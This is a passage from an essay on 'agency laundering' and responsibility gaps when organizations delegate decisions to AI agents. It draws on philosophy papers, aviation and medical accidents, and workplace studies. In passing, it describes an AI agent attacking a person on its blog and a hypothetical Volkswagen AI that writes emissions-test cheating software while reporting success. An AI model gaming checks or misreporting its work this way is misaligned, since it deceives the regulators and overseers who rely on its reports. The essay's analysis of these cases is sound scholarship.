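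Rubel and colleagues report that the court also set limits for later cases. Judges must weigh all the relevant factors. They may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating factor. Any report that includes the scores must warn of their limitations. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the ruling leaves responsibility with the trial judge, so using COMPAS in this way is not laundering. By contrast, they argue, a court that wrote only that it agreed with the COMPAS report would launder its agency, despite its careful deliberation.

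They note that in the real case, the judge may have been influenced by the scores and then found reasons to fit them. If so, the written reasons would hide how much the software contributed, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. An appeal court that reads only those reasons could hardly tell, because a long criminal record will usually contain something to support a high score.

*Loomis* is also a poor model for uncheckable work, because the judge could have sentenced Loomis without COMPAS. A shop owner who cannot read code has no independent reason to think an agent's payment software works. If delegators always had to supply their own reasons for a result, they could not delegate uncheckable work. The ruling therefore helps people who can add their own judgment to the machine's, but people like the shop owner are closer to the agency with the scoring software and have to rely on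 their reasons for delegating.

### Relying on a surgeon

Most people have to rely on work they cannot check. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) describes leaving a medical decision to a doctor, or a legal one to a lawyer, as "reasoned delegation", in which an expert's reasoning replaces or supplements one's own. Nobody accuses the patient of dodging responsibility. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) draws on theories of organization in which people delegate because others have expertise or information they lack. On these theories, delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it.

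Human experts are opaque too. Matthias observes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we cannot look into other people's heads to see what they know, and that we use examinations and psychological tests to get around this. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues more broadly that gaps in knowledge and control are common among humans, and that if such gaps were enough to remove moral responsibility, we would have to give up on it altogether.

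The comparison fails in one important way, because an expert can answer for the work. Suppose a hospital manager who cannot tell a good operation from a bad one hires a surgeon. If an operation goes wrong, the manager can explain the hiring by pointing to the surgeon's licence and record, and the surgeon can explain the operation. The patient can question both, and the surgeon may lose the licence. If the manager gives the surgeon's job to an AI agent, the manager can still explain that choice, perhaps with test results better than any surgeon's, but nobody can both explain the operation and answer for it.

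A hospital manager who uses an AI agent to operate on patients is not laundering agency if the manager tells them beforehand that nobody will be able to answer for the agent's decisions, and why the hospital uses it anyway, because the manager has hidden nothing. But that manager has more to justify than one who hires a surgeon, because the manager has also chosen to leave patients with nobody to question about the operation.

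It also matters who bears the risk. Patients who choose a surgeon risk their own bodies and owe few people an explanation. Most delegators accused of laundering risk somebody else's job, money or reputation, so they are more like the hospital manager than the patient.

Mateescu proposes conditions that would make delegating to an agent more like supervising a professional. Users should decide what the agent may do and set limits on it. They should also be able to follow what it did, interrupt or overrule it, and keep up their own skills. They need not understand its internal workings, but they should be able to work out why it acted and on what authority. Many careless delegators would fail these conditions. But the conditions protect the person who uses the agent, while laundering wrongs the people that person is accountable to. A bank could meet all of them and still falsely tell a rejected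 applicant that a loan officer had made the decision.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The argument that nobody is responsible starts from control. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has that control. It describes what the machine will do, and operators accept responsibility for that by switching it on. If you use a candle in the normal way and burn down your house, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

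Sometimes nobody has enough control. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society blames no one and shares the cost, through taxes or insurance for example. Matthias argues that machines that learn will make such cases much more common, and gives four examples:

- The Mars vehicle steers itself, using video images it has stored of ground it has already crossed. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.
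- An elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the best possible waiting times. But it learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors on the way.
- A program looks for lung cancer cells in images of biopsies. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, at the price of more false alarms, which can cause healthy people great distress and expense.
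- A robot dog, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Rubel and colleagues took their example of the unsafe toy from this one.

The lung cancer program comes closest to uncheckable work, because its makers intended it for places, such as poor rural areas, that have no experienced pathologist to confirm its diagnoses. Matthias remarks that if every machine could have an expert to supervise it, nobody would need the machine. A clinic without a pathologist has a very good reason to delegate, because its patients might otherwise get no diagnosis. Matthias adds that supervision can also be impossible "for economic reasons", which is less convincing, since a company that finds reviewers too expensive has chosen to go without them and can explain that choice.

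Matthias describes programmers losing control by degrees. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct any part of it. Someone who trains a neural network ends up with a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, and has to test the network to find out what it has learned. If the network goes on learning while in use, the tests go out of date. An autonomous agent also works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in. Matthias had search-engine crawlers and robot pets in mind, but this last point fits today's AI agents well, even those that do not learn while in use, because what they do depends on the files, web pages and people they come across.

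Matthias's argument covers less than it seems to. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of its dangers. So even if nobody is responsible for the half hour on the 34th floor, somebody may be responsible for installing that system. Matthias also says that knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not help, because this guarantees nothing about any one of them. That is true of a single failure, but an owner who knows the figure knows what risk they are taking with the people in the building and can say why they took it.

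The review article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. Not every blameless accident meets this definition. The sandstorm on Mars is probably just bad luck, since few people would feel that anyone had to answer for it. The case of the injured child is a better candidate for a responsibility gap.

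Someone may also be able to explain a harm when nobody is to blame for it. Danaher cites a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that treats having nobody to explain a harm, nobody to blame for it, and nobody to pay compensation as separate gaps. The distinction matters because laundering consists in failing to give an account. Perhaps nobody could fairly blame a bank for one strange loan refusal by its agent, but the bank can still explain why it lets an agent refuse loans.

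### Denying that there is a gap

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the idea that technology creates responsibility gaps. As Danaher summarizes the argument, if we can trace a harm back to some human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then we were wrong to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

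Denying that responsibility gaps exist does not settle whether a delegator launders agency, so we still have to look at what the delegator did. If we can trace the harm to the delegator, they have responsibility that they might be hiding. If we cannot trace it to anyone, there is no responsibility to hide, which is what defenders of delegation wanted to show.

Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) draws on theories in which demanding answers is a key way to locate responsibility. If that is right, delegators who deflect questions do harm even when they are not responsible, because they make it harder to find out who is.

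Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio go further than Tigard and hold that responsibility always leads back to people. *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) treats the responsibility gap as a fallacy and attributes it to "sociotechnical blindness", which means talking about a machine as if nobody had designed it, paid for it or switched it on. In the robot dog example, they argue, the designers gave the dog the goal of saving its battery and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

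They also argue that machines are less unpredictable than they seem. A Roomba's owner cannot say exactly where the robot vacuum will go next but can be sure it will not fly. When Twitter users taught a Microsoft chatbot to repeat racial slurs, its tweets were unexpected, but it did not start using online banking. AI agents are harder to predict than these examples suggest, because an agent with a web browser and a command line can do most of what a person can do at a computer, quite possibly including online banking. But somebody has to give the agent those tools. The operator of MJ Rathbun could not foresee the attack on Scott Shambaugh in any detail, but had given the agent a blog and told it to post often.

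In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. The software reduced emissions during the test and then let them rise again, in some cases to 40 times the legal limit. Top managers said the engineers had done this on their own. In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) imagine a future Volkswagen that has replaced its engineers with an advanced AI. Its managers tell the AI to make the car pass the test without making it more expensive. The AI reports success, and the agency later discovers that the AI has written the same kind of cheating software.

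Johnson and Verdicchio divide the action among a user who wants something done, a designer who works out how, and an artifact that does it. The future AI is the designer and the cheating software is the artifact. Both help cause the fraud, but in Johnson and Verdicchio's view neither has intentions, so only the managers can be responsible. If the managers also had people build the AI, one has to ask what the managers and developers were thinking at the time. The managers may have wanted a machine that would solve problems legally or not, or the developers may never have asked whether it would have to obey any laws. Johnson and Verdicchio claim only that the inquiry always ends with people, and do not say who would be guilty of what.

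The arrangement they imagined in 2018 is now an ordinary way to use an AI agent. Their view makes it hard for a delegator to say that nobody is responsible, but their reason for it is practical. They see responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, and want to place it where it will make bad outcomes less likely. This shows that holding the managers responsible would be useful, but a critic could reply that it may still be unfair if the managers had no way of knowing. *Find the Gap* takes a kinder version of the same idea from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think our practices of holding people responsible are justified because they help to make people more responsible.

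### Hiding behind a gap

Agency laundering hides a responsibility that someone has, whereas a responsibility gap means that nobody is responsible, so the same outcome cannot involve both. But people make several decisions on the way to an outcome, and the gap may not cover all of them. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the robot dog galloping into the child, but somebody decided to sell the dog. The manufacturer in the toy example can therefore launder its agency by invoking a gap, even if the gap is real, because the unpredictability of learning machines may excuse the collision but not the sale.

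A delegator can also set things up in advance so that nobody can explain a decision. Rubel and colleagues describe this kind of preemptive laundering, and they note that any gap the system creates will help. Suppose a landlord, tired of rejected applicants asking for reasons, replaces the employees who used to write them with an AI agent that keeps no records. The landlord can then truthfully say that nobody knows why an application failed. The public agency with the scoring software may also have created a gap, but it did so to make assessments less arbitrary and can say so to anyone who asks, whereas the landlord cannot admit the real reason for switching to the agent without defeating the purpose.

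Laundering in advance fits the definition of laundering a little awkwardly. Under that definition, a launderer fails to account for events they are morally responsible for. If the gap is real, the landlord seems not to be responsible for the individual rejections. One could reply that the earlier choice makes the landlord responsible for them, as a captain may be responsible for a wreck because they chose to start drinking. Or one could say that the landlord launders only the decision to stop keeping reasons. On either reading, the landlord owes the applicants an explanation.

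### Tragic choices

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that we should welcome some of them. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have good grounds for saving the younger one but will still feel the duty to the other. Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If you believe you got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you drop the old belief. But if you have to choose between a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, you may choose Aruba and go on wishing you had seen New York.

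Some people persuade themselves that such a choice was not tragic, and others make it and live with the guilt. People can also hand the choice to someone else, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a field they both claim. But whoever takes on hard choices for others may suffer for it. Danaher gives the example of moderators who look at disturbing posts so that Facebook's users do not have to. A machine could take on the choice without distress, assuming machines do not suffer. People get this benefit only if they do not then look for a human to hold responsible.

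The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegators keep all their responsibility. In an example that Danaher adapts from Di Nucci, a hospital's managers let a machine decide how to divide money among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate may be blameless even if the division of the money is not. The farmers, for example, were right to go to an arbitrator, and doing so does not make them responsible for where the fence goes. Danaher also questions whether the managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves. If the choice was tragic, it would have been unfair to blame them for how they made it.

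Danaher gives much the same answer to the charge of agency laundering. If people should not have to carry the responsibility for a tragic choice, little of value is lost when they pass it to a machine. But Danaher admits that unscrupulous people will claim to face tragic choices when they do not. So before anyone delegates such a choice, people should openly discuss whether it is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. Social insurance funds could compensate victims of serious and unexpected harm by the machine.

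### Ordinary business tasks

Most of the work that companies give to AI agents does not involve tragic choices in this sense. Water damage to a kitchen was either gradual or sudden, and payment software either charges customers the right amount or does not. The answers may be hard to check, but they are right or wrong, and a company that gets one right has no conflicting duty left to regret. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, so it does not cover a company that says "nobody is responsible" for an agent's mistake in a routine task.

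Some business decisions may qualify. Danaher thinks decisions about how to share out scarce resources are often tragic, and companies make many of them. A manager who has to dismiss 50 of 500 people may find every possible list unfair to somebody. Having an AI agent draw up the list would spare the manager some guilt, but the people on it would have nobody to ask why they were chosen. They have less reason to accept this than the farmers, who both agreed to go to an arbitrator.

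Danaher would delegate a tragic choice only to a system we are confident is reliable and takes account of the competing considerations. A company can test reliability on routine work by checking a random sample, but a tragic choice has no right answer to compare the machine's answer with. The manager could check that the agent had followed instructions, such as giving a certain weight to each year of service, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that is itself a tragic choice.

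Danaher discusses a version of this objection that came out of the debate over COMPAS. Researchers showed that a risk score cannot satisfy every standard of fairness at once, so whoever designs one has to choose among them explicitly, whereas a human judge could have left the choice vague. Danaher replies that designers can also build systems that do not reveal how they balance the considerations, and that this may sometimes be better. But it is hard to see how anyone could then be confident that the system balances them properly.

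The manager could also draw lots, which needs no AI and treats everyone alike. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes the right answer, but prefers to have a machine weigh the considerations when there are very many or when they are not evenly balanced. However, the less evenly balanced they are, the stronger the reasons for one list over another, and the stronger the employees' claim to hear those reasons. A manager who followed Danaher's advice would explain to the staff, before handing over the list, why the choice was tragic and why an agent should make it. The delegation would then be openly owned, and the staff could still object to it.

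## The case that the blame lands on employees instead

A company that blames its AI agent for a mistake invites questions about why it used the agent. Blaming an employee may raise fewer questions, since everybody knows that people make mistakes. Some critics therefore think that organizations shift blame to the worker nearest the AI more than to the AI itself. Many companies have not decided who is responsible for their AI systems. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when these systems go wrong. In such a company, the employee whose name is on the work is the easiest person to blame.

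### The crash of Air France Flight 447

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the automated system's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

One of Elish's cases is an Air France Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that measurement, so it disconnected and left the pilots in a mode without the usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled back the stick to climb. The stall alarm sounded, but the pilot kept raising the nose, although the standard remedy is to lower it.

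The cockpit's design made matters worse. The controls do not let one pilot feel what the other is doing, and for a time one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the alarm. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the alarm came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

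French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, along with the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes this partly to aviation rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it software flies. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over on time to a pilot who has spent years mostly watching it fly, and the pilot panics, the certification rules can classify the failure only as pilot error.

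The pilots bore some of the blame. Elish thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But people who looked only at the pilots had no reason to ask why engineers, managers and regulators relied on a sudden handover when decades of research had shown that people cope badly with them.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but showed an error message indicating it had not, so they gave the dose again. The New York Times reported a "computer mistake", and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had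 already found the fault, and because the technicians had no sign of trouble except patients' complaints of pain.

If Elish is right, employees who approve an AI agent's work are most at risk of blame when a mistake looks obvious afterwards. Much of the work that people can't check carries this risk. Nobody can read forty thousand contracts to check a summary of them, but once someone discovers that the summary missed an important clause, anyone can open the right contract and ask why the reviewer didn't. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mainly American news coverage, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

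### Two minutes per claim

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone laundering their agency, because it can arise without anyone planning it or vouching for the worker. But an organization can also create one by giving an employee a job that nobody could do properly. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* summarizes Ben Wagner's paper on such jobs, *Liable, but Not in Control?*, as saying that many supposedly automated systems rely on people to correct mistakes or replace the system's decisions, but that their design can make this impossible. Wagner's tests include whether people have enough time, training and experience to decide well, and whether they are tired or so used to the process that they no longer pay attention.

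When a job fails these tests, Wagner calls the system "quasi-autonomous" and says the people in it "have responsibility but little agency". In Rubel and colleagues' terms, these people are causally responsible but lack capacity responsibility, so they are not morally responsible for the result.

Suppose the insurer whose AI agent decides 4,000 claims a month responds to complaints by hiring one employee to approve every decision. The employee has two minutes and 15 seconds for each claim, but a proper review takes an hour. The insurer now tells claimants in its letters that "a claims specialist has reviewed your case".

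The insurer can launder its agency through this reviewer as it could through the agent. It is still responsible for its customers' claims, but it has made the reviewer part of the explanation for every refusal, since none goes out without the reviewer's approval. It also vouches for the reviewer by using the word "specialist". The policyholder with the flooded kitchen will imagine somebody studying the photographs and not suspect that the agent in effect made the decision. If the policyholder proves that the refusal was wrong, the insurer can apologize for the specialist's mistake and promise more training without ever having to explain why it allowed two minutes for an hour's work.

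Rubel and colleagues' own example is a self-driving car with a human backup who has too little time to react. They leave open whether putting a person in that role amounts to vouching for them, and whether it hides the larger system's role, but the insurer does both in its letter.

Suppose the agent still makes 120 mistakes a month, and the reviewer catches 40 of them. The other 80 go out with the reviewer's approval. Anyone who investigates one of these will find that the reviewer had the file open and missed something an hour's reading would have revealed, which looks like carelessness. Only someone who asks how many files the reviewer handles will see that the insurer made such mistakes inevitable. The reviewer is still useful, because 40 customers a month get a better decision. The insurer could honestly tell customers that an employee looks at each decision for about two minutes and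 catches some of the errors.

Medsker and Virmani make a related complaint about companies that market AI systems as autonomous. Such systems typically rely on people to correct them, including data annotators, content moderators and junior staff on short-term contracts. Medsker and Virmani argue that calling these systems autonomous hides the workers and also exposes them to liability. A company can leave the workers out of its advertising and still blame them after an accident.

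### Explaining someone else's decision

Employees may also have to explain decisions they had no part in. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI or other decision software: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people in a category they call management, including a recruiting director and two crew members at a chain. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the systems they used.

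Lee and colleagues found that the AI had a different role in each field. In healthcare it was an assistant that flagged abnormalities or suggested diagnoses, while doctors made the final decision and were responsible for it. In finance it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans and left bank staff to tell the customer. In management it was a kind of manager, because employers expected people to follow its schedules and recommendations unless they could justify doing something else. The recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

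The bank employees, whom Lee and colleagues call "explainers-of-record", had the least control over the decisions they had to explain. One loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations get different answers, and could say little more than "I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had not properly taken this into account, but they had few ways to record the circumstances or change the decision. Lee and colleagues call the general pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI.

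They count workers as accountable if they have to justify a decision, explain it or absorb its consequences. Their evidence from the banks is mostly about explaining, which is a lighter burden than losing a bonus or a job over the software's mistake. But it matters for agency laundering, because the employee who has to explain a refused loan to a customer does not know why the software refused it and probably had no say in the bank's decision to use the software.

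The sample is small, and Lee and colleagues chose it for contrast. Each role came mainly from one field, so the researchers cannot tell whether the bankers' difficulties came from the AI's role or from something about banking. They interviewed no customers and none of the executives who decided to use the systems. They had also drawn on the same sessions for a 2024 paper, so the interviews predate today's AI agents, and some of the systems may have followed fixed rules.

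*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), a longer study of what employees do in this position, compared a German bank, a biotechnology company that develops plant varieties, and a consumer goods firm. In all three, senior managers had brought in an AI tool to make decisions that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule it, but they still had to present its decisions to clients. The fieldwork at the bank ran from 2019 to 2025 and included 70 interviews and informal conversations with loan officers and customers.

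The bank's system gave loan officers a few bullet points to explain each refusal. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which the same researchers wrote for managers, the officers often could not understand these explanations. The system might cite an "unstable financial situation" when refusing a customer with a steady income and no open loans. The officers feared that admitting their confusion would damage their standing as experts. Many hid the AI's role and gave bankers' usual reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds because of inflation, even when these were not the system's reasons.

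Mayer and colleagues call this masking, a term Barocas and Selbst use for hidden discrimination, which is unrelated. An officer who did not make the decision gives the customer a false account that leaves out the computer, which is the opposite of blaming it. It is harder to say who is laundering agency here. The officers hid the system's part more than their own, and nothing suggests that the bank asked them to. But the bank required them to justify its decisions without giving them reasons they could use, so it should have expected bad explanations.

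Masking did not work very well. Customers often left confused because the reasons they were given did not fit their finances. Several noticed that the officer was unsure and doubted that the officer understood the decision. The officers therefore lost respect over decisions they had not made, much as Elish would predict, but the bank also lost some customers to competitors.

Not every employee suffers from having to explain an AI's decisions. The consumer goods firm's recruiters adopted their selection tool enthusiastically. Mayer and colleagues identify three ways of explaining besides masking, which they call showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. Clients were more willing to accept the AI's decisions when experts learned what clients needed and adapted their explanations to it, and this strengthened the experts' authority. But clients may accept an explanation that doesn't give the real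 reason, as the loan officers hoped theirs would.

### When several agents share the work

The bank's loan system made one decision at a time, but a company can also pass a task through several AI agents. According to SmarterArticles, a conceptual paper in the journal Digital Society describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of such a workflow.

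Suppose the insurer uses one agent to describe the photographs, another to apply the terms of the policy and a third to write the letter. The first mistakes a burst pipe for a slow leak. The second correctly refuses to cover a slow leak, and the third explains the refusal clearly. The employee who approves the letter sees a decision that looks sensible, and would have to check the photographs to discover that it was wrong.

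An employee can be blamed even when nobody is morally responsible. Perhaps nobody in this example is morally responsible for misreading the photograph, but the policyholder will still complain to whoever approved the letter. SmarterArticles warns that the common advice to name an accountable person for each agent may only determine in advance which employee gets blamed. The cascade is a theoretical idea, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

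### Evidence that the AI gets some of the blame

Some evidence suggests that blame can also move away from employees. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the study presented the AI as an employee, managers placed 9 percentage points less accountability for errors on individuals and 8 points more on the AI. The managers also found 18% fewer errors. Fortune (2026) reports Kropp's view that employees who worked with humanlike AI tools were essentially becoming lazier.

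So a company may be able to shift blame toward the machine by how it describes the machine. These figures measure only how much the description changed people's judgments, and individuals could still have received most of the blame. The managers were also taking part in a study, with no angry customer or reporter asking them who was responsible. Finding fewer errors is bad for reviewers in any case, because more of an agent's mistakes will go out with their approval.

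### Reviewers who could have refused

Employees who check an AI agent's work are sometimes fairly to blame. Suppose the insurer hires the 27 reviewers it needs to read every claim properly, gives them all the photographs, and lets them overrule the agent without asking anyone. If one of them skims a file and approves a wrong refusal, that reviewer had a duty to check the claim, helped cause the result and could have known better. Calling this person a moral crumple zone would be a way to avoid blame. The doctors whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had similar authority, and one radiologist said that "we make the final call".

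Holding reviewers responsible may also make them better at the job. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that studies reduced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, by making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Greater proficiency with AI does not reliably reduce it. This is a good reason to hold the 27 reviewers responsible, but a much weaker reason to blame the reviewer with two minutes per claim, who can look harder at one file only by neglecting another.

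A reviewer may also be allowed to overrule the AI but find it hard to do so in practice. The recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation, but would then have to explain the choice to the team, while accepting it required little explanation. If the insurer made its reviewers write a page each time they overruled the agent and nothing when they agreed with it, the reviewers would probably object only in the clearest cases.

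The rushed reviewer is also partly at fault, because each approval suggests that they read the file, and they know they didn't really read it. They could tell their manager or refuse to sign, though they might lose their job, and the insurer could hire someone more compliant. It seems fair to blame them somewhat for keeping quiet, but not to blame them for 80 mistakes a month as if they had spent an hour on each file.

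The insurer is no less to blame when a reviewer also deserves blame, just as Facebook was no less to blame because of the part its users and advertisers played. The insurer still has to explain why it gave the decision to an agent, even if a careless reviewer also has to explain why they skimmed the file.

Some reviewers can't check the work they are given, however much time they have. Suppose the shop owner asks an employee who cannot read code to approve the agent's payment software. Even if the owner allows a week and promises to accept a refusal, the employee can't tell whether the software works. Their approval lets the owner blame them if it fails, without protecting the customers.

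## Whether laundering must be intended, and what people do when they can delegate to AI

A shop owner who asks an employee to approve code the employee cannot read may want someone to blame. The owner may also just feel more comfortable with a second signature, or may never have considered what the signature adds. The employee is in the same position in all three cases, but the owner launders agency in all three only if people can do so without intending to.

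### Laundering by accident

Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone can launder agency without planning to, but the 2021 version of *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* leaves open how morally important accidental laundering would be.

Their main example makes it hard to judge whether laundering must be intended, because the chair packs the committee deliberately. A different chair might appoint colleagues they consider sensible, not notice that all of them despise phlogiston studies, and sincerely expect an open debate. If the committee then abolished the subject and the chair told the phlogiston scholars that it had received a fair hearing, the chair would not be lying, but the scholars would know no more about what happened than if the chair had lied.

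Or suppose three home insurers each refuse a claim for a flooded kitchen "after a full assessment", and in each case an AI agent made the decision alone.

- The first insurer's director is a schemer, who bought the agent because customers give up sooner when there is no employee to argue with.
- The second director is a self-deceiver, who had doubts about the agent, decided that it must be fairer than tired staff, and never opened the vendor's test results.
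- The third director never thought about it. The phrase "full assessment" dates from when employees read every claim, and nobody changed the template.

Arguably, all three launder their agency, because their customers receive the same letter and are equally unable to object to the use of an agent. If laundering is wrong because it stops people from demanding reasons, the wrong occurs regardless of the director's state of mind.

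On the other hand, one can argue that a launderer must be hiding something, and the third director had nothing to hide. If a policyholder asked why the insurer had left the claim to an agent, this director could answer that it was cheaper and that nobody had reread the letter. That answer would be embarrassing, but it would be a proper account. The schemer could not answer truthfully without losing the advantage of having the agent. So accidental laundering may end once somebody asks why the insurer used an agent, and a director who keeps sending the same letter after that is no longer doing it by accident.

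It therefore seems reasonable to count all three cases as laundering but to blame the directors differently. Rubel and colleagues suggest a way to measure the difference. In a note about Facebook, they tie the degree of laundering to what the company could reasonably have known. The second director could have discovered the problem by opening the test results, and the third by reading one letter. Criminal law has a similar idea, wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid learning the truth.

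Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that people sometimes launder agency without intending to. People who use an opaque system often want to help those it affects understand it, so they describe it as if it were a person. A bank employee might tell a rejected applicant that the computer looked at their history and didn't think they could manage the repayments. The employee means well, but the computer only produced a score, and the bank chose the minimum score for approval. An applicant who thinks the computer has an opinion will try to change its mind, and may not think to ask the bank about the minimum it set.

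Johnston concludes that such explanations weaken people's ability to challenge a bad outcome. Johnston thinks explanations can help close responsibility gaps, but only if they avoid this mistake. The argument is philosophical, so it does not establish how often such descriptions mislead anyone. It does suggest that an honest employee who explains refusals in this way can produce much of the effect a schemer would want.

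### Moral wiggle room

The second director is the hardest of the three to judge. Leaving the test results unopened uses what Dana, Weber and Kuang called "moral wiggle room" in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). This is ambiguity that lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves. In one of their experiments, people chose between two payments. They could find out for free whether the higher payment left another person worse off, but many chose not to.

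Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2024) later defined wiggle room more precisely. As *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) summarizes their definition, wiggle room exists when something about a situation makes it hard to link a person's action to a selfish intention, leaving other justifications available. AI agents can provide a lot of wiggle room because few people know how an agent works or how good it is, and anyone who uses one can therefore usually find a respectable reason for doing so.

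Schemers and self-deceivers both want other people to believe the respectable reason, but self-deceivers also want to believe it themselves. Experiments are better suited to studying self-deceivers, because researchers can give people an excuse and see whether those people behave worse.

### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines provide such an excuse. It assumes that cheating is morally uncomfortable because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. Delegating should reduce this discomfort if people can get a machine to cheat without telling it how.

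They used a standard test of honesty in which a participant watches ten rolls of a die in private and reports each one, earning one US cent per spot reported. Participants who report honestly earn about 35 cents on average, and those who report ten sixes earn 60. Although the sums are trivial, earlier research found that behavior in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

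In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a machine report them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
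| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A dial gives people more ways to cheat a little than a choice among three datasets does, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls themselves.

The fall from 50% to 15% fits the theory of wiggle room well, because someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to state that a two should become a six. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95% to 75%, and it does not fit the theory, because a person who writes a dishonest rule states exactly how the machine should lie. Writing one such rule may be easier than telling ten separate lies, but the experiment does not establish the reason. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions in each study and found no clear pattern, so there is no direct evidence that the dial made people feel less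 guilty.

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the method was vaguer. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first study. If many participants had been looking for an excuse to cheat, more of them should have delegated when they could use the dial. They seem to have used an excuse when they had one, but not to have sought one out, which fits the self-deceiver better than the schemer.

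The next two studies are more relevant to AI agents because people gave their instructions in plain language. In one, 390 people wrote instructions for the dice task, both for a machine and for another person. Participants said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40%. But the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, and the readers saw no difference either.

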